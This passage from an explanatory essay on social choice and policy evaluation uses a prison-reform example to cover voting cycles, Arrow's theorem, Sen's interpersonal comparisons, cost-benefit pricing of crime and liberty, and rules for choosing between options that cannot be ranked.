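| A | K | S | R |
| B | S | R | K |
| C | R | K | S |

Groups B and C rank the policies as our two evaluators did, with ℓ at 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Group A dislikes both extra crime and extra prison spending, so it puts K first, but it dislikes the spending more.

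If the citizens vote on the policies two at a time, K beats S with the support of groups A and C, and S beats R with the support of A and B. But R beats K with the support of B and C, even though a person who preferred K to S and S to R would also prefer K to R. Whichever policy the ministry adopts, there is another that two-thirds of the citizens prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785.

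The cycle lets whoever arranges the votes decide the outcome, because the policy that enters last always wins. If K and S go first and the winner faces R, R wins. If S and R go first, K wins, and if R and K go first, S wins.

Everyone in this society has enough facts and can rank the policies. The problem arises only when we combine their rankings. It differs from the gap an official finds when she can't rank S and R, because the majority has a clear preference between every pair of policies. But those three preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

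If everyone used constant positive exchange rates, this particular cycle could not occur, even if people disagreed about the rates. As we saw, nobody who uses such rates puts K first, so anyone who ranks K above S must rank R first. If most people preferred K to S, R would therefore win both its votes. Similarly, if most people preferred K to R, S would win both its votes. A cycle requires K to beat R or S, so there can't be one. The cycle in our example depends on group A, which does put K first. With a different set of policies, people with constant rates could still end up in a cycle.

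The economist Duncan Black found a more general safeguard against cycles. Majority voting avoids them if we can place the options along a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. (Political scientists call such preferences *single-peaked*.) Voters who cared only about how much the state spends on prisons might fit this pattern, with S at one end, K in the middle and R at the other end. Group B doesn't, because it likes both ends better than the middle. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other line works for rankings like these. Each policy is some group's last choice, so whichever one we put in the middle, some group likes both ends better.

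### Arrow's theorem

Rittel and Webber complained that social science had not found a "social-welfare function", a rule that would show which decisions are best for society as a whole. The American economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved in 1951 that a wide class of such rules is impossible. He began by asking what any acceptable method of combining people's rankings should be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which in plain words are:

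- *Any preferences*: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *A proper ranking*: the result puts all the options in order, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence*: the order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

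Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting one citizen decide everything fails only the condition that rules out a dictator.

Independence is the least obvious condition, and a points system shows what it rules out. Suppose each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. K, S and R then get three points each. Now suppose group A changes its ranking to S first, K second and R last. S gets four points, R three and K two. S is now ahead of R, even though group A already preferred S to R and no other group has changed its ranking. Some people will accept this result because A's new ranking might suggest that it likes S more than it used to, but Arrow's framework excludes that inference because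 it uses only the order in which people rank the options.

People disagree about how much the theorem matters for democracy. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others think at least one of the theorem's conditions is unreasonable, which is clearly true in some settings. For example, if we knew that everyone's preferences were single-peaked, we wouldn't need a method that could handle every possible combination of rankings.

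Arrow assumed that each person has a complete ranking of the options, so his theorem does not show that liberty and safety, or S and R, are incommensurable. The difficulty he found would remain even if everyone had exact exchange rates between these values, as long as the method used only their rankings.

Majority votes can cycle even when voters share a common metric, money, and care about nothing else. Suppose three regions of equal size vote on how to share the $40m that S saves, and each wants as much as possible. A split of $25m, $15m and nothing loses to one of nothing, $25m and $15m, because the second and third regions both gain. That split loses to one of $15m, nothing and $25m, which in turn loses to the first.

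The theorem is more relevant to incommensurability if we replace people with criteria. Suppose an official knows only how each criterion ranks the policies, and wants a method that turns any such set of rankings into an overall one. Arrow's result applies to her too. A "dictator" is then a criterion that always prevails, which is what Griffin meant by one value trumping the others. Exchange rates between the criteria would let her avoid this result because they use more information than the rankings contain.

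### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, makes the corresponding point about people. Votes show that group C prefers R to S, but not whether S would ruin the lives of people in group C or only slightly annoy them. Arrow left out such information because he accepted the view, common among economists at the time, that comparing the welfare of different people is meaningless. Lionel Robbins, who did much to spread that view, wrote that "no common denominator of feelings" is possible.

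Sen also doubts that voting is the right way to judge social welfare, partly because people who don't vote have no say. This matters for prisons because many countries, including Britain, bar most convicted prisoners from voting. The victims of the 500 extra offences a year under S could vote, but they don't yet know they will be victims.

Measuring each person's welfare more precisely is not enough. Suppose a prisoner gains 10 units on his own scale from S, and a victim loses 20 on hers. If the units on the two scales are unrelated, we could multiply all the prisoner's numbers by 100, just as we can give a length in centimetres instead of metres. His gain becomes 1,000, although S benefits him no more than before, and the total changes from a loss of 10 to a gain of 980. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if we have cardinal measures of welfare but cannot compare them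 between people.

Even crude comparisons between people are enough to escape it. Suppose we could say which of any two people is worse off, but not by how much. The ministry could then compare the worst-off person under each policy and choose the policy where that person is least badly off. This rule is consistent and makes nobody a dictator, but it would be of little use here. If serious offences include murder, the worst-off person may be a murder victim under all three policies, and the rule would then leave out almost everything else in the table.

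To weigh everyone's losses, we have to compare the harm of prison with the harm of crime. Let *w* be the number of years in prison that would harm a typical prisoner as much as a typical serious offence harms its victim. For an evaluator who cares only about welfare, a year of liberty is worth 1/*w* offences, so ℓ is 1/*w*. If m is 2 and c is 50, as before, S beats R only when ℓ is above 0.43, so *w* must be below about 2.3. S beats K when *w* is below about 4.5, and R beats K for any value of *w*.

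The ministry doesn't need to know *w* exactly. Sen's example of a rough comparison is the emperor Nero, whose enjoyment of the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. We can be confident of this without putting a number on anyone's welfare. In the prison case, R is the best of the three policies if every reasonable estimate of *w* is above three, and S is the best if every reasonable estimate is below two.

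If the reasonable estimates run from one to five, they support only a *partial ordering*, a ranking with gaps, which again puts R above K and leaves S unplaced. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such rankings, because it applies only to rankings that cover every pair of options. Leaving gaps is an honest response to imprecise comparisons, but the ranking may then cover few pairs. Without any comparisons of welfare, a ministry could still rank one policy above another whenever all three groups agreed. The groups don't agree on any of the three pairs, so this ranking would leave out every comparison the ministry needs. It would only place S+, the version of S that saves an extra $1m, above S.

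Calling these disagreements ties would complete the ranking, but S+ would then tie with R, and R with S, even though S+ is better than S. The same pattern appears in one person's judgments in the small improvement argument. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if we allow such ties and keep Arrow's other conditions, there will be a group of people who each have a veto, so the society can never prefer one option to another against the wishes of any of them. If every citizen has a veto, almost every serious choice about prisons will end in a tie.

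So a more useful ranking requires narrower estimates of *w*, and to get them we have to decide what to compare. We could ask people how they feel, but Sen warns that people adapt to deprivation. A man who has served 15 years may say he is content because he has stopped wanting things that prison doesn't allow. A woman who was attacked near her home may report little distress now that she never goes out after dark. If we relied on their answers, we would underestimate both losses, possibly by different amounts.

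Sen prefers to look at people's capabilities, which are what they are able to do and be. The prisoner can't live with his children or choose his work, and the woman can't safely walk home at night. These facts remain true even if they have grown used to them. Capabilities are easier to observe than feelings, but there are many of them. We would still need to know how much being unable to walk home safely matters compared with being unable to live with one's children, which is another exchange rate between different values.

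An average also hides large differences. A year in prison may end one man's marriage and give another his first regular meals. The 500 offences could be mostly burglaries or mostly rapes. A ministry could calculate *w* separately for each kind of offence and sentence, but the answers would be harder to get for the kinds it most needs to know about, such as murder, where nobody can ask the victim how many years in prison would have been as bad.

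Even a perfect comparison of welfare would not satisfy everyone, because it would count a year in prison as the same loss whether the prisoner was guilty or innocent. Many people think guilt or innocence matters more than anything in the table. A retributivist in group C could accept that a year in prison harms a burglar twice as much as the burglary harmed his victim, and still deny that his loss should count for more, since he deserved it and she did not. To meet that objection, the ministry would have to decide how much to discount each prisoner's loss based on what he deserved, and the three groups could disagree about the discount as easily as they did about the policies.

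## What happens when prison reform is priced in money or health?

The ministry could price everything in the table to try to avoid estimating *w*, the number of prison-years that harm a prisoner as much as a serious offence harms its victim. Cost-benefit analysis converts each effect of a policy into money and adds up the results. *The Imprisoner's Dilemma* (Abrams, 2013) applies this method to American prisons. Abrams concedes that putting a dollar value on pain or fear may seem strange, but judges and juries do so whenever they award damages.

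### The sum for S and R

Suppose the ministry values a person-year of liberty at $50,000 and better conditions at $2,000 a year for each prisoner. If a serious offence costs $150,000, the yearly effects compared with K are:

| | S: shorter sentences | R: better prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | +$50m | 0 |
| Public money | +$40m | −$20m |
| Prison conditions | 0 | +$20m |
| Serious offences | −$45m | +$30m |
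| Total | +$45m | +$30m |

S is worth $15m more than R. The price of an offence is the least certain number here, so we can treat it as a variable, *p*. S is then worth $90m − 300*p*, and R is worth 200*p*. S is worth more than R when 500*p* is less than $90m, which is when an offence costs less than $180,000.

Our two earlier evaluators also set prices implicitly. Both would accept two extra offences for every $1m saved, which prices an offence at $500,000. The one who set ℓ at 0.5 therefore priced a year of liberty at $250,000, which is why she preferred S despite putting such a high price on crime.

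The table counts a dollar's worth of benefit to a prisoner the same as a dollar's worth to anyone else. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses count *standing*. If the ministry ignores prisoners' own gains, the rows for liberty and conditions disappear. S is then worth $40m − 300*p* and R is worth 200*p* − $20m, so S ranks first only if an offence costs less than $120,000. At $150,000, S comes to −$5m and R to +$10m. With the same facts and prices, S has dropped from first place to last, behind K.

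The ministry could also count a prisoner's gain at a fraction *s* of anyone else's. S is then the better choice when *p* is below $120,000 + $60,000*s*. When *p* is $150,000, the two policies tie at *s* = 0.5, so an official who counts prisoners' gains at 60% should choose S, and one who counts them at 40% should choose R.

Abrams includes the value of freedom in his calculations but notes that some studies leave it out. The economists Jeff Lewin and William Trumbull, for instance, argue that an analyst should not count criminals' gains, because the law forbids the acts that produce them. That is plausible for a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car, but not for a prisoner's wish to live with his children, which is not a gain from crime. A retributivist could still say that he has forfeited his liberty for as long as he deserves to be in prison, but she would have no such reason to ignore filthy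 cells, which no court ordered. If the ministry follows her and counts conditions but not liberty, S comes out ahead only when an offence costs less than $80,000, so her view favours R even more strongly than ignoring prisoners altogether would.

None of these calculations includes desert. Abrams thinks retribution should count, but he leaves it out because nobody has a good estimate of how much people value it. He suggests that readers can treat his results as an implicit bound on that value. In our example, S comes out $45m ahead of K when each offence is priced at $150,000, so a ministry that kept K for the sake of retribution would have to value retribution at $45,000 or more for each of the 1,000 person-years.

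This assumes that the prisoners deserve those years. If present sentences are too long, the term missing from the calculation favours S. It also assumes that the state can put a price on each year of deserved punishment, and many retributivists would reject any price.

### What an offence costs

Researchers price crime in two main ways. In the bottom-up method, they add up the harms: medical bills, lost wages, stolen property, and an amount for pain and suffering, usually based on jury awards to people with similar injuries. The British Home Office also builds its official table of crime costs from components. In the other method, researchers ask members of the public what they would pay for less crime. This should capture harms that the bottom-up method leaves out, such as fear among people who have never been victims.

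The two can give very different answers. These figures, which Abrams collected, are in 2010 dollars.

| Source of the price | Burglary | Robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up study, 1996 | $2,264 | $19,618 |
| Bottom-up study, 2008 | $4,418 | $47,078 |
| Willingness-to-pay survey, 2004 | $28,258 | $262,233 |
| John Roman's detailed jury awards, mean | $4,501 | $282,654 |
| John Roman's detailed jury awards, median | $792 | $90,052 |

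Suppose every serious offence in our jurisdiction were a robbery. The prices from the two bottom-up studies and Roman's median would favour S, while the prices from the survey and Roman's mean would favour R. None of the five prices falls between $120,000 and $180,000, so the choice of method would determine which option was favoured, whatever the ministry thought about standing.

Roman's mean is about three times his median because a few very violent robberies cost far more than the rest. If the extra robberies under S were a fair sample of all robberies, the mean would be the right figure, since the total harm is the number of robberies times their average cost. Abrams argues that the crimes a realistic reform adds are usually milder than average, but that depends on whom the ministry releases. Even a few grave crimes can dominate the total. If five of the 500 offences that separate S from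 R were murders at $9.2m each, they would add $92,000 to the average price of all 500.

*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) sets out the calculation behind the high price for burglary. The United States had about 100 million households and 4 million burglaries a year. Households in the 2004 survey would on average pay $100 a year for a programme that cut burglary by 10%, or 0.004 burglaries per household a year. Dividing $100 by 0.004 gives $25,000 per burglary, or about $32,000 in 2010 dollars.

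The division uses the true burglary rate, but the respondents may have had a different one in mind. If they thought burglary was twice as common as it was, they were offering $100 to avoid 0.008 burglaries, and the price per burglary should be $12,500. Roodman has some evidence for such mistakes. In a survey about juvenile crime, people in four states offered similar amounts for a 30% cut, although one state had twice as much juvenile crime as another. They seem to have been pricing the percentage without much idea of how many crimes it represented.

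### What a year of liberty is worth

Liberty seldom has a market price, but bail comes close, because a defendant who pays it can wait for trial at home. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) used data from a Philadelphia experiment in which some judges, chosen at random, received guidelines for setting bail. The guidelines led to much lower bail, so similar defendants faced different prices for their freedom. From the defendants' responses, the paper estimated that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. In a later article, Abrams gives $949 for people accused of serious offences and $6,770 for other defendants, though the second figure is very uncertain. Over a year, these come to about $3,800 and $27,500.

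Both figures would reverse the result in our table. When we price an offence at $150,000 and keep better conditions at $2,000 a prisoner, S ranks above R only if a year of liberty is worth more than $35,000.

How much a person will pay depends on how much he has. Only a quarter of the serious defendants had jobs, and those who did probably earned around $300 a week. A man with $1,000 can't offer $50,000 for a year of freedom, however much he wants it. Abrams says his estimates are probably too low because many defendants could not borrow. Taken literally, the method would also make a banker's year in prison a greater loss than a cleaner's, and hardly anyone would accept that as a basis for sentencing.

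Roodman gets his price from health economics instead. A *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY, is a year of life in full health. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of one, and death counts as zero. He values a QALY at $100,000, based on research into what Americans spend to save a year of life. He assumes that a year in prison is half as good as a year outside, which gives $50,000, the figure in our example. He admits that many other discounts are defensible. For comparison, he cites a World Health Organization weight of 0.494 for losing both legs without treatment. This method gives the banker's year and the cleaner's year the same price, but the discount of one half is Roodman's own judgment.

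In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson avoid dollar amounts by asking people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or had been victims gave much the same answers. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson and two colleagues who had devised the same method argue that it is fairer than asking for dollar amounts, because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

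If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, a year is as bad as twelve assaults. ℓ would then be 12 for such offences, whereas even the evaluator who cared more about liberty set it at 0.5. With ℓ at 12, S would easily come out ahead. Roodman reports prices of $22,000 to $89,000 for an aggravated assault, so a year in jail would cost between $264,000 and about $1.1m. Estimates of the value of a year of liberty therefore differ by a factor of more than 200.

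Multiplying the survey figure by twelve, though, assumes that the twelfth month is as bad as the first, and people may dread the shock of arrival more than the months that follow. The survey questions were also about jail before trial. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the law can't discount the suffering of people it presumes innocent, though they suspect that courts do so in practice. A convicted prisoner is no longer presumed innocent, so a ministry choosing between S and R still has to decide how much his suffering counts.

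### Does prison reduce crime?

These prices matter little until we know how many offences a policy causes or prevents. Roodman reviewed about three dozen experimental and near-experimental studies. He could reconstruct the data and code for eight, found significant problems in seven, and reinterpreted four. His best estimate is that, at typical margins in the United States, putting fewer people in prison has no net effect on crime outside prison. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was already funding prison reform, and he also set out the strongest case he could find that its grants would increase crime.

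Most of the evidence on deterrence is about American laws that made sentences much longer. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok studied California's "Three Strikes" law, under which a third conviction could bring 25 years to life. They compared people with two strikes against people whom the state had tried for a second strike but convicted of something less serious. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Prison And Crime*, a blog review of the research, the threat cut crime by 17% in the group facing it, but only by raising the expected sentence from about five years to about 20. Preventing one crime this way cost about $150,000 in prison spending, while the average crime cost society about $34,000. Roodman's reanalysis casts doubt on even this modest effect.

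Incapacitation is easier to detect. In 2011, California began keeping fewer people in prison for non-violent, non-sexual and less serious offences. In *Reasonable Doubt*, a summary of his review, Roodman (2017) estimates that each person-year of imprisonment avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes. He is most confident about the 1.2 vehicle thefts among them.

The dispute is mainly about what people do after release. Open Philanthropy published Roodman's count of 15 studies. Six found that more time or harsher conditions led to less crime afterwards, eight found more crime, and one found no difference. He gives more weight to five studies that followed the same people during and after prison. In four of them, extra crime after release at least cancelled out the crime that prison had prevented. In one of these studies, courts in Washington, DC, had assigned drug defendants to judges more or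 less at random. Defendants assigned to harsher judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years, even though they had spent more of that time locked up.

Norway is the best-known exception. Manudeep Bhuller and three other economists also compared defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges, and found that prison cut the chance of reoffending within five years by more than 25 percentage points. The benefit was concentrated among people who had not been working before prison, many of whom took part in job training and then found work. This is encouraging for R because Norwegian prisons are unusually decent and most sentences are short. But the study compared prison with no prison, so it did not test whether better prisons reduce reoffending more than worse ones.

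More recent work has not settled the matter. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) cites a 2021 meta-analysis of over 100 studies, which found that custody can make people worse than community sanctions do. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) simulates recruitment, imprisonment and reoffending in criminal cartels, and estimates that prison averts only 9% of what it calls their "cartel potential". The model covers one unusual kind of crime, so the 9% is not a reliable guide to others, such as burglary.

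### Effects or prices?

Roodman ends his review with a cost-benefit analysis, which lets readers separate disagreement about the effects of prison from disagreement about prices. He values one fewer person-year in prison at $92,000. This includes $50,000 for liberty, $16,000 for earnings the prisoner would otherwise lose, and $26,000 for savings on prisons, after subtracting $5,000 for the food, housing and services that prisoners receive. He compares this benefit with the cost of any extra crime, which is zero on his own reading of the evidence. On the pessimistic reading, the cost is $27,000 at bottom-up prices and $92,000 at willingness-to-pay prices.

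The first row below gives his results. The second adapts them by leaving out everything that goes to the prisoner.

| Net benefit per person-year | No effect on crime | Pessimistic effects, low prices | Pessimistic effects, high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting prisoners' gains | $92,000 | $65,000 | $0 |
| Leaving them out | $31,000 | $4,000 | −$61,000 |

At low prices, even someone who rejects Roodman's reading of every study would favour release, though only just if she ignores prisoners' gains. At high prices, she would find that release breaks even or makes a loss. Moving from low to high prices lowers her estimate of release's net benefit by $65,000 a year, more than twice the difference that the choice of effects makes at low prices. About $46,000 of that comes from the price of burglary alone. If Roodman is right that the net effect is zero, the price of burglary makes no difference.

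The uncertainty from crime prices and the statistical uncertainty are closer in size in *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022). It estimates that the fall in crime from treating offenders is worth $9,185 with low crime prices and $23,077 with high ones, about two and a half times as much. The top of each estimate's confidence interval is a little over three times the bottom, so the statistical uncertainty is slightly larger.

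Roodman's range may also be too narrow. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who builds quantitative forecasts, objects that the studies measure small changes over short periods (Sempere, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*). He expects that if sentences became much shorter, more people would decide crime was worth the risk, though perhaps only a generation later. An experiment that follows defendants for four years could not detect such a delayed effect. The objection matters for S, which would cut the prison population by a tenth. But Sempere admits that he doesn't know the literature well, and he bases his expectation on a general belief that incentives matter rather than on a measured effect.

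### Buying life-years

The ministry could count in QALYs instead of dollars. On Roodman's figures, a person-year of liberty is worth half a QALY, so S gains 500. R's better conditions, at $2,000 a prisoner, come to 0.02 QALYs each, or 200 in all. If a serious offence causes a loss of 1.5 QALYs, S loses 450 through extra crime and R gains 300 through reduced crime. The net gain is 50 QALYs for S and 500 for R.

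R looks far better only because the comparison omits money. S leaves the ministry with $60m more than R does, so the result depends on what the ministry could do with that money. If it could buy health at $100,000 a QALY, the $60m would buy 600 QALYs. That would put S ahead by 150 QALYs, which are worth the same $15m as before.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, faced a similar question when it was deciding whether to fund criminal justice reform. It thought American prison populations might be cut by 10% without any loss of safety, and it liked that both conservatives and progressives were interested in reform. Its *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) also says that the foundation was very uncertain how much good its money would do and had not carefully quantified the costs of imprisonment.

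The foundation later adopted a formula for grants whose effects it could estimate. It valued each year of incarceration averted at $50,000 for prison and $100,000 for jail, and wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the grant. A $1m grant therefore had to avert at least 2,000 prison-years, at no more than $500 each, before any allowance for uncertainty. In 2019, the foundation tentatively raised its bar for new programmes to about 1,000 times, because the charity evaluator GiveWell was finding global health charities that good. At that bar, averting a prison-year could cost no more than $50. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the justice programme, said with many caveats that its grants produced benefits worth about 250 times their cost. She also thought that keeping a jail bed empty for a year might be worth $250,000, which would have raised the estimated benefits of jail reform without any change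 in what the grants did.

In 2021 the foundation turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with about $50m to spend over three and a half years. It said it did this because it could do more good per dollar through global aid. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* reports earlier grants of more than $130m over six years. Sempere counts $199.6m between 2013 and 2021, and the money for Just Impact probably explains part of the difference.

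Sempere thinks the foundation should have left sooner. He estimated the cost per QALY of reforming the whole American system, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, giving cash to poor households through GiveDirectly, and distributing mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation.

| Programme | Average cost per QALY | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of the whole system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
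| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 |

He first estimated that systemic reform costs an average of $76,000 per QALY, then corrected the figure after readers pointed out a mistake. He had averaged the possible costs per QALY instead of dividing the cost by the average number of QALYs gained. Suppose a $1,000 grant is equally likely to gain one QALY or 100. The cost per QALY is then either $1,000 or $10, which averages $505. But a funder who makes many such grants gains an average of 50.5 QALYs from each, and so pays about $20 per QALY. The correction also lowered the estimate for Rikers from $5,000 to $837 per QALY, close to the figure for GiveDirectly.

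The inputs are rougher than they look in the table. Sempere assumes that a year in prison takes away between 0.2 and 6 QALYs, although a year of life in full health is worth only one. He says he is stretching the unit to allow for prison being much worse than death. He also leaves out savings on prisons and any extra crime, and considers these omissions among the weakest parts of his model. Even so, his range for mosquito nets is entirely below his range for systemic reform.

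Supporters of the grants object that counting QALYs misses the grants' aim, which was to build a movement that could change public opinion and make later reforms cheaper. Sempere's model can accommodate this objection because it already includes a small chance of transforming the whole system. People who expect more from a movement could raise that probability and still count in QALYs. A funder who thinks the state is wronging the people it imprisons has a stronger objection. She wants to end an injustice, and QALYs measure how bad a year in prison is but not whether the prisoner should be there.

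The foundation compares programmes for people alive today by one standard, but for farm animals and the distant future it divides its money among different moral outlooks, a practice it calls worldview diversification. Criminal justice was in the first group, so it had to compete with programmes such as mosquito nets. Sempere would like more comparison between the two groups, and suspects that worldview diversification has become an agreement between programmes not to challenge one another.

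If a prison ministry applied the foundation's reasoning, the $60m that separates S from R would buy about 245,000 QALYs in malarial countries, at $245 each, and that would outweigh everything else in the table. Most ministries would say that the money belongs to their own taxpayers. That is also a decision about standing, and it affects the result far more than the decision about prisoners.

### What the sum is good for

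Many of the inputs are contestable, but the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost-benefit analysis as a practical way to find policies that improve people's lives overall. They don't claim that a positive total makes a policy right. On this view, a ministry can accept that S comes out $15m ahead and still reject it as unjust. The missing row for desert is therefore a reason to consider more than the total, but not to discard it. Adler has also argued for giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, which would help with the problem of the banker and the cleaner.

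Another common defence of pricing is that it makes trade-offs visible. In our example, the thresholds do this better than the total. Two officials who price an offence at $60,000 and $100,000 can stop arguing, because S beats R at both prices whether or not prisoners' gains count. Two who agree on $150,000 but prefer different options can see that they disagree about whether those gains should count. A ministry that published only "S: +$15m" would hide these facts, and would deserve Sunstein's complaint that a single score leaves out what the public needs to know.

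Defenders also say that the method exposes wasteful policies. Nobody needs prices to reject a dominated policy, but prices can also expose waste where neither policy dominates. If the effects of S and R add up, doing both is worth $90m − 100*p*, compared with $90m − 300*p* for S alone. Doing both is therefore better at any positive price of crime, although it does not dominate S alone, which saves more money. R costs $2,000 a prisoner and gives each prisoner better conditions worth $2,000, so adding it reduces crime at no net cost.

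This result helps even an official who has no fixed exchange rate. Suppose she prices an offence at $150,000 but thinks a year of liberty could reasonably be valued anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000. S and R break even at $35,000, which is within that range, so the calculation can't rank them for her. Doing both beats S at any value of liberty, and beats R whenever a year of liberty is worth more than $5,000, so she can choose both without settling what liberty is worth. A colleague who ignored prisoners' gains would value doing both at $5m and R alone at $10m, and so would leave sentences as they are.

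## How can a choice be justified without a common metric?

Doing both S and R let the official avoid saying what a year of liberty is worth. Suppose parliament will pass only one prison bill this year, so she must choose S, R or the present policy, K. She still finds every value of ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable, with m at 2 and c at 50, so she ranks R above K but can't say where S ranks. Waiting until she can rank all three would mean keeping K. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

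### Four rules for choosing

*Optimisation* requires her to choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative. None of the three qualifies, because K is worse than R, and neither S nor R is at least as good as the other. An optimiser therefore has no justified choice here.

Sen's rule of *maximisation* requires only that no available option be better than the one she chooses. S and R both pass, and K fails because R is better. Sen illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. He prefers to think that one stack was probably better but the ass couldn't tell which, though people usually say it was indifferent. On his reading, the ass died because it would accept only the best, when it should have eaten either. A ministry that keeps K for years because it can't rank S and R makes the same mistake. Sen admits that a maximiser can't work out by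 reasoning alone which of the unbeaten options to take.

*Comparativism* is Chang's view that a choice is justified by a positive relation between the options. She means it to hold for everyone, including people who decide based on duties rather than consequences. Unlike optimisation, it permits either S or R if they are on a par, but neither if they are incomparable.

*Satisficing* permits any option that is good enough. Optimisers and maximisers agree that people should sometimes settle for less, if only to save effort for something more important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisficers also claim that settling can be justified in itself, for example because moderation is a virtue. Suppose the official counts a policy as good enough if it does not increase the number of serious offences. The rules then permit the following.

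| Rule | K | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | no | no | no |
| Maximisation | no | yes | yes |
| Comparativism, if S and R are on a par | no | yes | yes |
| Comparativism, if S and R are incomparable | no | no | no |
| Satisficing, with no rise in offences | yes | no | yes |

Satisficing is the only rule that permits K even though the official thinks R is better. That is hard to defend in a ministry. Someone who declines a second dessert gives up her own pleasure, but when an official settles for K, other people lose out, including the victims of 200 offences that R would have prevented. The result also depends mostly on the target, since only S would pass if "good enough" meant saving money.

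Maximisation looks like the best of the four for her purposes. It rules out K, and she doesn't have to know whether S and R are on a par or incomparable. But it is applied to each choice separately, and this can go wrong when one choice follows another.

### Losing by permitted steps

Suppose the ministry has adopted S. A year later it reconsiders, finds that S is not better than R, and switches to R. The year after that, it looks at shorter sentences again. Some contracts have lapsed, so the policy would now save $39m a year instead of $40m. This version, S−, scores between −22 and 278 across the official's range, while R scores 210, so R is not better than S− and the ministry may switch again. If it does, it will have a policy that is worse than S and no better in any respect.

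Maximisation would not have permitted S− if the original S had still been available, but the ministry compared the options one pair at a time, and S was gone by the time S− came up. The loss could also grow beyond $1m. If each return to shorter sentences saved $1m less than the last, then after 34 rounds the policy would save only $6m a year. It would still score 212 at the top of the official's range, just above R, so the next switch would be permitted too. R would be at least as good at every value in the range only when the savings fell to $5m.

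The ministry could also end up paying to return to where it started. If someone offered to restore the original S for $500,000, the ministry would have good reason to pay, since S is better than S−. It would then face the same choice as before, with $500,000 less.

### Three replies

John Broome thinks that people who choose a career in law over one in music have also chosen law over any worse career in music. If someone later offers them a worse musical career, they should stay in law because they have already decided. In the same way, when the ministry gave up S for R, it also decided against S−.

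Broome allows people to change their minds, provided they repudiate the earlier choice. They may end up worse off, but he doesn't think this alone makes them irrational. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling.

Governments can repudiate earlier choices more easily than individuals can, because elections replace the people who made them. When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and paused the early-release scheme in England and Wales, nobody had to assume he had once agreed with it. But this makes Broome's reply less reassuring, because a series of governments could each disown the last one's decision without being inconsistent, and the public would still lose $1m a year at every round.

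Nien-hê Hsieh, another philosopher, argues that the reasons for choosing an option also count against constantly switching. Someone who changes career every year has in effect chosen no career, and most careers go well only for people who stay in them. R also needs sustained commitment, because staff need training and workshops take time to build. A ministry that dropped R after a year would have spent $20m and might have prevented few of the 200 offences.

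This part of his reply applies equally after an election, because a new minister inherits the half-built workshops. It is weaker where little is lost by switching, as may be the case when a ministry only changes release dates. Hsieh also suggests that a successful career may require a person to value what is distinctive about it, so that the attractions of other careers no longer apply to her in the same way. A new minister has no such attachment to her predecessor's policy and may have won office by attacking it.

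Chang distinguishes between given reasons, which come from facts, and *will-based reasons*, which we create by committing ourselves. When two options are on a par, the given reasons don't settle which to choose. A person who commits to one of them creates a further reason to choose it, and that reason still applies if she faces the same choice again. So if the ministry had committed itself to R, it would have had a reason to refuse S−.

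A person who commits herself to music is mostly deciding about her own life, but a minister who commits to R is deciding for prisoners and future victims. It isn't obvious that her will can give them, or the next minister, a reason to accept her choice. A statute or a ten-year budget comes closer to doing so, since it binds the ministry whoever runs it. But the next parliament can repeal both, and we would then have to say whose will created the reason it ignored.

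A ministry could get much of the same protection by checking new policies against its own records. Its rule would be never to adopt a policy worse than one it had given up, unless the new policy was better than its current one. This would block the move from R to S−, but allow it if R turned out so badly that S− was clearly better. New ministers could follow the rule without sharing anyone's commitments, as long as they accepted their predecessors' judgment that S was better than S−.

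### When nobody knows which outcome will follow

So far the official has known what each choice would lead to. Hare's *Take the sugar* raises a problem for people who lack a ranking and are also unsure what each choice will lead to. The problem starts from the pattern behind the small improvement argument, which Hare calls being insensitive to mild sweetening. A person with this attitude may feel "tortured ambivalence".

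Suppose the ministry must choose between two drafts of its bill before a court decides how to read an older law. The court is equally likely to read that law narrowly or broadly. As before, S+ is S with an extra $1m saved. Let R+ be R at $19m a year instead of $20m.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Draft X | S+ | R+ |
| Draft Y | R | S |

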